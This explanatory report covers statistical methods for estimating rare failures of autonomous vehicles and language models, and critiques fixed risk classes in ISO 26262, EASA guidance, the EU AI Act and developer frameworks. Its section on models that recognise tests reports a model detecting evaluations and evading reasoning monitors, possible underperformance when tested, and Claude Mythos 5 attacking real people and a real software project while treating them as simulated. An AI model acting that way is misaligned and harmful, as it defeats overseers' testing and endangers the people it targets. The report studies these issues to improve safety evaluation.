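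Importance sampling is also difficult when a test involves many decisions over time, because the weights of the individual decisions multiply. If the testers double the probability of an aggressive manoeuvre by another driver at each of 20 moments, a run with all 20 manoeuvres has a weight of about one in a million. A few runs with large weights can then dominate the estimate and make it unreliable.

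In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) reduced this problem by changing the traffic only at critical moments. The surrounding vehicles drove as people normally do until a dangerous encounter became possible. A trained model then chose whether one of them should, for example, cut in front of the car under test. The researchers removed the uneventful stretches from the model's training data, so it learned only from the moments that affected safety. The weights also depended only on those moments.

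Researchers tested a real automated car on test tracks while a computer simulated the surrounding traffic. Their method evaluated the car's crash rate 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary driving would have. At the lower end of that range, a test that takes 294 million miles of ordinary driving would take 294,000. The result would still be the crash rate in the researchers' model of traffic, which they had built from records of human driving.

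### Searching for likely failures

Some methods look for failures without measuring how often they occur. Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues introduced one in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2015) and applied it to a version of ACAS X. A learning program controls the disturbances in a simulation, such as sensor noise or a pilot's slow response, and searches for a sequence of them that ends in a collision.

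The program also has to favor plausible sequences, since almost any aircraft would crash under a long enough run of bad luck. For each disturbance, it receives a reward equal to the logarithm of that disturbance's probability. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the most likely path to failure gets the highest total. For example, three disturbances that each have a 1% probability have a joint probability of one in a million. A single disturbance with a probability of one in 10,000 would score higher if it also led to a collision.

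Finding the most likely path to failure does not establish the overall failure rate. If there were 1,000 other paths with a probability of one in 100,000 each, the failure rate would be about 1%, or 100 times the probability of the most likely path. In *Cross-Layer Reliability Assessment of Learning-Enabled UAV Navigation through Adversarial Edge-Case Discovery*, Panda (2026) also distinguishes between finding failures and quantifying their risk. In Panda's simulations, misleading navigation signals found by a search cut a drone's mission success rate from about 98% to 28–29%. This result establishes a weakness, but it does not measure how often the drone would fail in normal use, because an attacker chose the signals.

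### Edge cases written by language models

Language models can now write test scenarios. In *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026) used two small models that run on a laptop. They tested a simulated robot that had to visit numbered tiles around the edge of a circular room without hitting obstacles. One model proposed a layout, the other criticised it, and the first revised it. The robot then attempted each layout 50 times.

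If the robot succeeded in at most 45 of the 50 attempts, had more than 24 collisions or reached fewer than three-quarters of the tiles on average, the software requested similar layouts. Otherwise it requested something new and supplied descriptions of recent layouts to avoid repetition. Hodge and colleagues compared 512 of these layouts with two sets of 512 random ones.

The robot failed more often and had more collisions on the generated layouts. In one of the worst, which had a dense cluster of obstacles near the starting point, it collided 89 times in 50 attempts and ran out of time in 15 of them. Engineers could use the written descriptions to group the failures by theme and see that such clusters were a common trigger. Identifying a trigger this way moves a scenario from unknown and hazardous to known and hazardous, in the terms of ISO 21448.

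But the generated layouts were less varied. The model usually placed the maximum of 10 obstacles and 20 tiles, often in regular patterns such as circles and blocking lines. Some of the extra failures may therefore come from more crowded rooms. A comparison with equally crowded random layouts could have checked this. The model also sometimes exceeded the limit of 10 obstacles, so some layouts were outside the specified conditions. One of the random sets contained an extreme failure too.

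Hodge and colleagues recommend using both kinds of test, with random layouts for breadth and generated ones for difficulty. They report no overall failure rate and acknowledge that they have no absolute measure of coverage. Estimating a failure rate would require knowing the probability of each layout in real use. This probability is the f(x) in importance sampling, and a language model does not supply it.

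### What simulators leave out

All methods that rely on simulation can test only what the simulator's designers built into it. If nobody has modelled a police traffic break, neither importance sampling nor a search can produce one. Simulated sensors may also miss effects such as glare in fog. Hodge and colleagues accept that their simulation does not fully replicate a real environment.

Defenders of simulation can reply that the failures it finds are easy to check. Engineers can reproduce the situation on a test track, as Feng and colleagues did with a real car and simulated traffic, and discard the failure if it does not occur. They can also compare simulated traffic with recordings and correct the differences. These checks work well for events that somebody has recorded or imagined.

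For the rest, testers can split the total failure rate into failures from modelled situations and failures from unmodelled ones. Simulation can estimate the modelled part very precisely. Only real-world use provides evidence about the unmodelled part, and the rule of three applies again there. After 100 million miles without a failure from an unmodelled situation, the upper bound on the rate of such failures is still 3 per 100 million miles, however many simulations the engineers have run.

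### Extrapolating from near misses

Data from real driving can show how close a car came to failing, which a count of crashes leaves out. A car that stops 20 centimetres from a cyclist has not failed, but it has come closer to failing than one that stops 5 metres away. Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics, uses the largest values in a data set to estimate the probability of even larger ones.

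Engineers begin by choosing a measure of danger and a high threshold u. A theorem from the 1970s, due to Pickands and to Balkema and de Haan, states that for a wide range of distributions the amount y by which values exceed a high enough threshold follows approximately one family of curves, the generalized Pareto distribution:

P(X > u + y, given X > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ describes how far values typically go beyond the threshold. The shape ξ describes how quickly the tail thins out. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ), an exponential tail. A positive ξ means a heavier tail, and a negative ξ means the values have an upper limit.

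Suppose, for example, that once every 10,000 miles a car needs to brake harder than 5 metres per second squared to avoid a collision. The scale σ is 0.5, and the car cannot brake harder than 9 metres per second squared, so it crashes only if the braking it needs exceeds the threshold of 5 by at least 4. The table shows how strongly the predicted crash rate depends on the shape.

| Shape ξ | Share of hard-braking events that end in a crash | Miles per crash |
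|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.00001% | 98 billion |
| 0 | 0.034% | 30 million |
| 0.1 | 0.28% | 3.6 million |

A million miles of driving would provide about 100 hard-braking events. The standard error of ξ would then be about 0.1, so the data could not distinguish between the three rows, even if the engineers knew σ exactly. With 100 million miles, the standard error would fall to 0.01, and the predictions for ξ one standard error either side of zero would range from 22 million to 42 million miles per crash. But by then the fleet would already have had about three crashes to count.

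A more basic objection is that the tail may change shape beyond the range of the data. For example, moderate braking events may come from dense traffic, while crashes may come from objects the car never detects. The car would not brake for those objects, so no amount of braking data would predict the crashes.

Engineers can partly test for this by raising the threshold to see whether the estimate of ξ stays stable, or by fitting the curve to the first half of the data and comparing its predictions with the second half. These checks can expose a bad fit within the observed range but cannot confirm the shape beyond it. They support a modest extrapolation better than a very long one.

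### Forecasting rare outputs of language models

Testers can measure near misses directly in language models. A model chooses each token at random, using probabilities it has calculated. If it refuses a dangerous request, testers can still calculate or estimate the probability that it would have complied. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls this the elicitation probability of a query. Two queries that both produce refusals may have elicitation probabilities of one in a hundred and one in a billion, a difference that a pass-or-fail test would miss.

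Small probabilities add up over many queries. If 10,000 queries each have a probability of one in 10,000 of producing a harmful output, the chance of at least one such output is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63%. The most dangerous queries usually contribute much of the total risk, so Jones and colleagues forecast how the highest elicitation probability grows with the number of queries. The method has four steps:

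1. Collect a sample of, say, 1,000 queries and find the elicitation probability p of each.
2. Convert each probability into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). The score rises with p but spreads out the very small values.
3. Take the ten highest scores. Fit a straight line through them that relates each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that reach it.
4. Extend the line to rarer queries, such as the top one in 100,000, and convert the score back into a probability.

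The straight line corresponds to an exponential tail for ψ, the generalized Pareto distribution with ξ equal to zero. On the original scale, the logarithm of the probability shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the top 1% of queries in the sample start at a probability of 10⁻⁹, and the top 0.1% start at 10⁻⁶. The exponent has shrunk from 9 to 6, a factor of two-thirds, so the forecast is that the top 0.01% start at 10⁻⁴.

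| Number of queries | Exponent | Highest expected probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9 | 1 in a billion |
| 1,000 | 6 | 1 in a million |
| 10,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 100,000 | 2.67 | 1 in 460 |
| 1 million | 1.78 | 1 in 60 |

A test of 1,000 queries would almost certainly have shown no failures, but according to the forecast, a service handling far more queries would receive some with a real chance of causing one.

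Jones and colleagues tested the method on four models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku. Another model wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemical or biological substances. The researchers used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others, then compared the forecast with the actual value. In most of these tests, they measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, because a model can calculate that without generating many answers.

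The forecasts were useful but rough. They were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, which implies that some of the other forecasts were off by factors of thousands. Many of those errors involved probabilities too small to matter much in practice, and the average error on the ordinary probability scale was less than 0.02. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones, had an average error factor of about 250. Its forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the tail method. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than those that are too high, because developers may rely on them when deciding to release a model.

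The tail method's advantage over the bell curve was much larger when estimating the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a fixed level, such as 50%. Its estimates were off by an average factor of 6 to 7, while the bell curve's were off by a factor of 2,000 to 11,000. The bell curve fits ordinary queries well, but a small error in its tail produces a huge error in the estimated frequency of extreme ones.

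Measuring the probability of one exact sentence misses other ways a model could give the same information. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues therefore generated 100 or more answers to each of 10,000 queries and counted those containing a keyword that indicated the information. In three-quarters of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the highest probability would exceed 50%. Another experiment used multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, and varied the instructions that set the model's role. The method again did better than the bell curve at forecasting how often a role would lead the model to choose the harmful answer, but its forecasts were still off by an average factor of about 11.

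There are several conditions in which the forecast can break down:

- The line depends on only ten scores, so one unusual query in the sample can tilt it. If the probability for the top 0.1% in the example above were about three times lower, the forecast for 100,000 queries would be five times lower.
- A small sample may not reach the part of the tail where the straight line begins. Errors were generally larger with 100 queries than with 1,000.
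- The method assumes that later queries resemble the sample. Attackers who learn from refusals and change their approach would break this assumption, as would users who find a new purpose for the model.
- The experiments extended the forecasts by at most three orders of magnitude. Going from 1,000 queries to a billion requires six. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work at that scale but had no practical way to check.

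The theoretical case for a straight line is also incomplete. Extreme value theory allows three types of tail, and Jones and colleagues chose theirs partly by analogy with the regular way language models improve with more training. Their main defence is that the line predicted the results on queries they had held back, which supports using it at similar scales and for similar queries. They suggest testing the fit of all three types in each case and adding a margin of uncertainty, which would make the forecasts more trustworthy.

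### Models that recognise tests

A language model may behave differently in testing than in use because it can pick up clues that a conversation is a test, whereas a car's software behaves the same way on a test track as on an identical road. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026), reported more signs that the model detected when it was being evaluated. In some tests the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

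Every method in this section assumes that a model behaves in tests as it does in real use, and a model that can recognise tests undermines that assumption. Suppose a model recognises 90% of tests and never misbehaves in those. Out of 1,000 tests without a failure, only 100 provide evidence about its ordinary behaviour, and the testers would not know which 100. The upper bound on its failure rate therefore rises from 0.3% to 3%. Elicitation probabilities have the same weakness, since a model that recognises a test may assign a lower probability to the harmful answer than it would in real use.

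A model that believes a situation is an exercise may also behave worse than it would if it believed the situation was real. In the UK AI Security Institute's July test, Claude Mythos 5 described real people as simulated while it attacked them. Because recognizing a test can bias the results in either direction, testers cannot apply a fixed correction for it.

Developers can make tests harder for a model to recognise by building them from real conversations. Jones and colleagues propose sampling queries from past use or a small trial release. They do this mainly so that the queries match those in deployment, but it would also remove many of the clues that a test is artificial. This method works less well for dangerous tasks, because developers cannot let an agent attack a real network as a test.

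Researchers can also change the model instead of the test. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes experiments that suppressed internal activity patterns associated with recognising a test. The model misbehaved more in some of these experiments, which suggests that recognising the test had been improving its results. The size of such an increase gives developers a rough idea of how far to trust the original score. However, suppressing these patterns may also affect other behaviour, and researchers may not have found all the relevant patterns.

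## Why do fixed risk classes misjudge systems at extremes?

Companies have to decide how carefully to build a system before they know how it will behave in rare conditions. Many rely on a risk class, a grade given to a system or hazard that determines which safety requirements apply. Engineers, regulators or the companies assign it in advance, based on the use they expect. Carmakers, aviation regulators, the European Union and the developers of advanced AI models use different schemes, each of which can underestimate a system's risk in extreme conditions.

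### Cars: severity, exposure and controllability

ISO 26262 is the main international standard on faults in the electronics and software of road vehicles. Engineers take each hazard in each driving situation and rate it on three scales:

- Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (injuries that are fatal or that the victim may well not survive).
- Exposure runs from E0 (a situation so unlikely that engineers can ignore it) to E4 (a situation that arises on almost every drive).
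- Controllability runs from C0 (people can generally avoid the harm) to C3 (fewer than 90% of drivers or other people involved could avoid it).

The ratings determine the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), which runs from A to D, with D the strictest. If none of the three ratings is zero, their sum gives the same result as the standard's table. A total of 10 means class D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. Below 7, ordinary quality management is enough.

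Suppose a fault could make a car swerve, the result would probably be fatal (S3), and most people could not prevent it (C3). The risk class then depends only on how often the driving situation arises.

| Exposure | How often the situation arises | Total | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| E4 | On almost every drive | 3 + 4 + 3 = 10 | D |
| E3 | At least once a month for an average driver | 3 + 3 + 3 = 9 | C |
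| E2 | A few times a year for most drivers | 3 + 2 + 3 = 8 | B |
| E1 | Less than once a year for most drivers | 3 + 1 + 3 = 7 | A |

The hazard is equally deadly in all four rows, but the requirements differ greatly. The standard sets a target for class D of less than one dangerous random hardware failure per 100 million hours. It sets no such target for class A and recommends less demanding design and testing methods.

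The reduction is sound when failures are independent of the situation. The rate of harm is then the failure rate multiplied by the share of driving time spent in the situation and by the share of failures that nobody can control. Suppose nobody can control the swerve. If the situation takes up 50% of driving time and the fault occurs once in 100 million hours, it causes harm once in 200 million hours. If the situation takes up only 0.05% of driving time, the fault could occur once in 100,000 hours and cause harm at the same rate. This reasoning applies to a cracked solder joint, because it is no more likely to fail on a road the driver seldom uses.

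Grading risk by exposure puts hazards in rare situations in a lower class. This often misjudges a learned model, because a rare situation can itself cause the failure: developers have few examples of it, so the model may handle it badly. If a situation is 1,000 times as rare as ordinary driving but the model is 10,000 times as likely to fail in it, it causes ten times as much harm as ordinary driving, assuming the failures are equally severe. Grading by exposure would still put it in a lower class. ISO 21448 formally covers a model that misreads a scene without any fault, but engineers would make the same mistake if they discounted rare situations there too.

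### When many class A hazards add up to class D

Grading situations separately can also understate their combined risk, which is another form of the long-tail problem. ISO 26262 treats a situation as E4 if it takes up more than 10% of driving time. Suppose a car can swerve in 300 non-overlapping situations, each taking up 0.05% of driving time. Each is E1 and receives class A. Together they take up 15% of driving time, which would be E4 and class D.

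The standard has two safeguards against this. It includes a warning against dividing situations so finely that the class drops inappropriately. It also requires engineers to give each safety goal, such as "the car must not swerve unintentionally", the highest class of any hazard it covers. If the same swerve can happen on an ordinary motorway, class D applies to the whole goal and protects people in the rare situations too.

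The second safeguard does not help with the 300 situations, because the highest of 300 class A ratings is still A. Someone has to notice that the situations belong together, which is harder with a learned model, whose failures in low sun, on wet tarmac and beside a mirrored building may look unrelated until engineers find a common cause. Corner cases, in which several unlikely situations coincide, can receive even less protection. If the combination is rarer than E1, then under the 2018 edition engineers can argue that even an uncontrollable, fatal hazard needs no ASIL.

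Exposure also depends on who uses the car. Suppose a situation arises once every 20,000 miles. A private driver who covers 12,000 miles a year would meet it less than once a year, which makes it E1. Waymo's cars average roughly 46,000 miles a year, if 4,500 of them share 4 million miles a week, so each would meet it about twice a year, which is closer to E2. The whole fleet would meet it about 200 times a week, but ISO 26262 excludes the number of vehicles from the exposure rating. That is reasonable if the aim is to give every passenger the same protection, but less so for a city that wants to know how many accidents to expect.

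Controllability can change from minute to minute. In Uber's test car in Tempe, an attentive operator would have had time to brake or steer, but the operator was watching a video. Engineers might have rated the car's failure to brake as C2 if they assumed an attentive operator, and C3 if they assumed a distracted one. With S3 and E4, moving from C2 to C3 raises the risk class from C to D. Engineers cannot make this mistake with a driverless car, because nobody is at the wheel.

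### Aviation: who has authority

Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper grades AI systems on six levels by how they share authority with the person using them. Authority here means the ability to decide without the other's approval.

| Level | What the system does | User's authority |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Helps to gather or analyse information | Full |
| 1B | Helps the user to choose an action | Full |
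| 2A | Acts automatically while the user directs it and can check every decision | Full |
| 2B | Makes and carries out some decisions under supervision | Partial |
| 3A | Decides and acts, but the user can override it after an alert | Limited |
| 3B | Decides and acts without a user | None |

By these definitions, the landing aid would be at level 1A if it only displayed the aircraft's deviation from the approach path, level 1B if it advised the pilot whether to land, and level 2A if it flew the approach but the pilot could abandon the landing at any moment.

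Issue 02 calls EASA's AI level "static". The level reflects the highest capability the system offers and does not change with the phase of flight or when part of the system fails, as it can in some other schemes for grading automation. An applicant in doubt between two levels has to assume the higher one. A system that normally gives advice but can land the aircraft alone if the pilot collapses receives the level for the emergency landing, even if that landing never happens. The scheme therefore already uses an extreme condition to grade the system's own behaviour.

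The scheme is weaker on extreme conditions that affect the person. Suppose low sun dazzles the landing aid's camera and the pilot at the same time. The pilot still has full authority and can abandon the landing, but cannot see the runway well enough to check the display. The system remains at level 1A even though the pilot's authority has become much harder to use well.

EASA reduces this problem by grading criticality separately. An assurance level reflects how serious a failure would be, and for aircraft it runs from A (catastrophic) to E (no effect on safety). A simple display can therefore have a low AI level but a high assurance level. Because experience is limited, EASA would at first accept supervised learning, which trains a model on examples with correct answers, only in components that contain nothing at assurance level A or B. For unsupervised learning, which uses examples without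 answers, the initial limit is level D. These limits keep both kinds of learning out of the most critical functions, where a wrong AI level could have the worst consequences.

EASA also tells applicants to classify the high-level task instead of dividing the system into small functions. A small function may run without supervision simply because nobody needs to supervise it, and grading it alone could give the whole system too high a level. For carmakers, dividing situations too finely has the opposite effect and lowers the class.

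### What EASA's later proposals changed

EASA has since begun to turn this guidance into rules. The terms of reference in EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness* base that work on Issue 02. The first proposal, NPA 2025-07, appeared on November 10, 2025, according to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025).

The proposal kept the two separate grades. EASA explained in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article for the aviation training industry, that the proposal classifies systems by their level of authority and uses safety impact as "an additional criterion" for adjusting the requirements. The main change is that the proposal creates one framework for all aviation sectors, which EASA planned to connect to existing aviation regulations through a second proposal. The framework still limits criticality at first and does not allow safety-related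 systems to learn while in service. The ban on learning makes a static level easier to justify, because a frozen model cannot gradually change into something the original classification did not cover, although the conditions around it can still change.

In 2026 EASA proposed Issue 03, which extends the technical guidance to level 3, where the user may be remote or absent. Issue 02 had defined level 3 but gave guidance only for levels 1 and 2.

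Pilots object to the direction of these changes. The European Cockpit Association told Halldale that rules should not grant AI systems even limited operational authority in safety-critical work. It also warned that a system at the edge of its operational design domain may stop answering, or invent an answer without telling the user. At level 2B, a system that stopped answering would hand all its tasks back to the pilot when conditions were already unusual. The level describes how the pilot and system share the work when the system is functioning, so it gives little indication of how difficult that handover would be. EASA's guidance asks applicants to describe such degraded operation, but separately from the classification.

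There is little practical experience with the higher levels. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, said in the same article that EASA expected no approvals at levels 2 or 3A before 2035, and none at level 3B before 2050.

### The EU AI Act: intended purpose

The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, as the consolidated text in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. However, companies do not have to calculate this combination to classify a system. Article 6 makes a system high-risk in two ways:

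1. The system is a safety component of a product covered by the laws in Annex I, or is itself such a product, and the product needs an independent assessment before sale. Annex I covers lifts and medical devices, for example.
2. The system has one of the uses in Annex III, which include screening job applicants, grading students and assessing creditworthiness.

Both depend mainly on the intended purpose, the use the provider describes in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents. The provider is usually the company that develops the system and sells it under its own name.

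A system with an Annex III use is not classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk and meets one of four conditions: it performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work a person has already completed, detects patterns in earlier decisions without replacing proper human review, or prepares for an assessment. A system that profiles people is always high-risk. Providers decide whether an exemption applies, but they must document their reasoning and register the system.

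These exemptions are based on what a system normally does. Suppose a recruitment tool only rearranges job applications into a standard format, which its provider considers a narrow procedural task. It works well on ordinary applications and has no influence on most decisions. But when an application has an unusual layout, the tool drops ten years of experience, and the recruiter rejects the applicant because of the omission.

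The Act's definition of intended purpose includes the conditions of use, so a provider can specify that a camera system is for daylight only. Night use then counts as misuse. Article 9, which applies only to high-risk systems, requires the provider to evaluate the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse and to test the system against thresholds set in advance. The Act therefore requires companies to look beyond normal use only after a system has been classified as high-risk, and that classification is based largely on intended use.

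### Amendments, dates and guidelines

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July 27, changed the EU's definition of a safety component. It explains that the old definition was unclear and could have made too many systems high-risk. The new definition excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of functions such as convenience, service efficiency or performance optimisation. However, Article 6(1b) makes an exception for any system whose failure "would endanger health and safety".

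If software that assigns lifts to calls fails on an ordinary day, people wait longer, so the software appears to serve only efficiency. During a fire, the same failure could take people to a burning floor unless a separate fire control overrides it. Paragraph 1b does not specify which conditions to consider, so a provider who thinks only of normal days would leave the software out of the high-risk class, while one who considers fires might include it. The exception still improves on a test of purpose alone because it makes the consequences of failure relevant to the class.

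The amendments also postponed the high-risk requirements to December 2, 2027 for systems with Annex III uses and to August 2, 2028 for those covered through Annex I. Systems on the market before the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly. If one unit of a model was lawfully on sale before that date, the provider can keep selling identical units. Moving a system to harsher conditions without changing its design may therefore not bring it under the rules. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design has not changed.

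The class leads to different rules for some products. Cars and aircraft mostly remain under their own safety laws, and the European Parliament and Council moved machinery into this group too. They also require future aviation rules on AI safety components to take account of the Act's high-risk requirements.

On May 19, 2026, the European Commission published draft guidelines on classification. The compliance company Secure Privacy (2026) reports that the consultation closed on July 23 and that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

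Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the intended purpose of a chatbot or other general-purpose system includes high-risk uses if the provider presents the system as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude those uses. Excluding a use in the terms of service is not enough if the marketing promotes that use. This makes it harder for providers to choose their own risk class through careful wording.

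It does not help with dangerous situations that fall outside the listed uses. Annex III includes the triage of emergency patients, but not ordinary conversation with someone in distress. A chatbot whose safeguards weaken after hundreds of messages may be more dangerous to a suicidal user than many high-risk systems are to their users. The weakening alone would not make the chatbot high-risk, although other parts of the Act or other laws may apply.

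The Commission reviews Annex III every year and can add uses, but only in areas the annex already covers. Before adding a use, it must consider how widely people use such systems, whether a person can override them, what harm they have already caused and whether that harm is reversible. Several of these factors vary with operating conditions. They influence which uses are listed, but an individual system's class still depends mainly on whether its use is on the list.

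### General-purpose models and training compute

The Act treats general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, separately from the systems that companies build with them. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the Act regulates systems based on their risks and general-purpose models based on their capabilities.

Capability is hard to define in law, so the Act relies partly on training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations has high-impact capabilities and poses systemic risk, and it places extra duties on the model's provider. The provider can contest this presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk on other grounds.

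For many language models, training compute is roughly six times the number of weights multiplied by the number of tokens in the training data. A model with 100 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens needs

6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ operations

and falls just below the threshold. With 17 trillion tokens, it needs 1.02 × 10²⁵ and falls above it. The two models would probably behave almost identically.

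Training compute is a poor guide to behaviour at extremes because it does not change when a company gives the model passwords, internet access or a task lasting several days. Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project under those conditions. Compute also becomes a worse guide to capability as developers learn to train equally capable models with less of it. It appeals to regulators because developers can estimate it before training and nobody has to agree on a test.

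### Capability levels and the test set-up

Developers of the most advanced models assign their own risk classes. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, introduced AI safety levels modelled loosely on the biosafety levels of laboratories. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for each type of dangerous capability it tracks, such as cybersecurity. A model reaches "High" if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and "Critical" if it could open up new ones. OpenAI requires safeguards before release for models at either level, and also during development for those at Critical.

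These classes reflect the hazard more closely than classes defined by purpose, because they are based on what a model has done in tests. However, test results depend on the set-up, which includes the instructions, the tools, the time allowed and the software that connects the model to the task.

GPT-6.2 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar, game-like environments, show how large the effect can be. According to ARC Prize, which runs the test and is quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026), the model scored 100% with a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one. ARC-AGI-3 does not measure dangerous capabilities, but if a developer drew the line between two risk classes at 80% on a test with a similar spread, the model's class would depend on the set-up.

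Both scores are valid. The standard set-up is better for comparing models because every model works under the same conditions, while the adapted set-up is better evidence of what a model can do when somebody puts effort into helping it. For a dangerous capability, the adapted score matters more, since an attacker can spend months improving the set-up after release.

The number of attempts has a similar effect. If a model succeeds at a harmful task in 2% of attempts, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. A developer who allows one attempt could therefore assign the model a different risk level than one who allows 100.

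Developers can sensibly respond by testing with the strongest set-up they can build and leaving a margin below the threshold, but they cannot try every set-up that users will invent. A high score proves that a capability exists, but a low score may mean only that the testers missed the right set-up, or that the model detected the test and underperformed.

Even a correct capability level does not determine how dangerous a particular use is. A highly capable model that can only answer questions about a company's holiday policy has few ways to cause serious harm, while a less capable one with control of a hospital's computers could cause a great deal. Developers can account for access in their safeguards, but the capability level stays the same regardless of what the model can access.

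### The common fault

All four schemes assign a class in advance, based on expected use or a limited set of tests, but the hazard varies with operating conditions. A class can therefore be correct for the expected conditions and badly wrong for others.

A small calculation makes the fault precise. Let p(c) be the share of operating time spent in condition c, and h(c) the rate of dangerous failures in that condition. The average rate is

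H = Σ p(c) × h(c)

Suppose a regulator assigns systems to the lower risk class if they average fewer than 10 dangerous failures per billion hours. A system has a rate of 5 in ordinary weather and 5,000 in heavy snow, and its developer expects heavy snow 0.05% of the time. The average is 0.9995 × 5 + 0.0005 × 5,000, or about 7.5, so the system belongs in the lower class. A customer then uses the same system, unmodified, where heavy snow makes up 5% of operating time. The average rises to about 255, more than 25 times the limit.

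The class is wrong for the second customer because the mix of conditions has changed. It also doesn't show the first customer that their system is 1,000 times as likely to fail during the few hours of snow. Correcting the mix would fix only the first of these errors.

The schemes do not use this formula, and they hold different things fixed.

| Scheme | What sets the class | What can change without changing it | Built-in protection |
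|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Severity, exposure and controllability in each situation | The customer's mix of situations; the driver's attention | Highest class applies to the whole safety goal |
| EASA's AI levels | Authority shared between system and user | The user's ability to check the system | Highest capability counts; criticality has its own grade |
| AI Act, systems | Mainly intended purpose | Conditions within the same purpose | Test of what a failure would endanger, for safety components |
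| AI Act, general-purpose models | Partly training compute | Tools, permissions and length of task | Commission can designate smaller models |
| Developers' levels | Capability in tests | Users' set-ups and permissions | Stronger test set-ups and safety margins |

ISO 26262 deals with varying conditions most directly, since engineers grade a hazard separately in each situation. They go wrong when they treat each situation's frequency as fixed and give less protection in the rare ones. The AI Act deals with varying conditions least directly, because two systems with the same purpose usually get the same class, however different their surroundings.

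### Why use fixed classes at all?

The best argument for fixed classes is that many safety decisions must be made before a system is used. A manufacturer cannot add a second steering motor when a car reaches an icy road, or collect better training data while an aircraft is landing. It has to know how rigorous the design process must be before that process begins, and a class that changed with the weather would be useless for this purpose. Operating limits can change with the weather, so they are a better way to handle such variation.

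Fixed classes also give companies legal certainty, because companies can find out what the law requires before they invest, and a court can check whether they complied. If a system instead had to meet stricter requirements "whenever it becomes dangerous", a company might not learn that it had broken the law until after an accident. The AI Act has not provided this certainty smoothly. It entered into force in August 2024, but its definition of a safety component changed two years later, and providers then had to wait for final guidelines. The amending regulation lists unclear definitions and late standards among the problems. These are faults in how the EU drew and explained the categories, and a case-by-case system would probably have been even less predictable.

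Fixed classes also cost less to apply. A provider with 500 customers can classify its product once, whereas assessing each customer's conditions separately would take 500 studies, which large companies could afford more easily than small ones. The European Parliament and Council gave the risk of much higher implementation costs as a reason for postponing the high-risk requirements. The saving is justified when customers' conditions are similar, but when they differ as much as in the snow example, it comes from leaving out the information that matters most.

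Equal treatment is a stronger argument for rules about people's rights than for rules about physical safety. Two companies that sell software for screening job applicants should face the same duties, and an applicant's protection should not depend on which country's regulator handled the case. Weather and lighting have little effect on such software, so it is reasonable to classify it by purpose. But two camera systems with the same purpose may face very different hazards if one operates in a warehouse and the other in a snowstorm, so giving them identical requirements treats unlike cases alike.

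Defenders are also partly right that fixed classes are harder to manipulate, since a company cannot negotiate a lower grade for each product. But companies can still manipulate the facts that determine the class by describing a purpose narrowly, dividing driving situations into small pieces, or stopping training just below a compute threshold. The rules against splitting situations and against empty disclaimers exist because these tactics are easy to foresee. Case-by-case assessment has the same weakness, and the company usually knows more about its product than the regulator. Fixed classes at least make some manipulation visible, because outsiders can compare the published rule with the company's sales materials.

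### Grading by the worst case

A more ambitious defence of fixed classes is to base them on the worst condition the system could meet. The hazard would then never exceed the class, however much conditions varied. EASA does this for authority, which it classifies by the system's highest capability, and ISO 26262 does it within each safety goal.

Classifying a system by its worst case works well when engineers can identify that case and afford to design for it. A lift has a maximum load and a known height, so its designers can calculate the worst fall and build the brakes to prevent it. A risk class based on that fall remains valid on an ordinary day, when the brakes are stronger than necessary.

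Basing a risk class on the worst case works less well for a learned system whose worst failures nobody has found. A worst case based on known conditions may leave out the condition that causes an accident. Engineers can partly avoid this problem by grading the possible consequences instead of the conditions that lead to them. They may not know what will make a car's camera fail, but they know that the car can hit somebody at full speed. A class based on that consequence covers unforeseen edge cases because it does not depend on predicting them.

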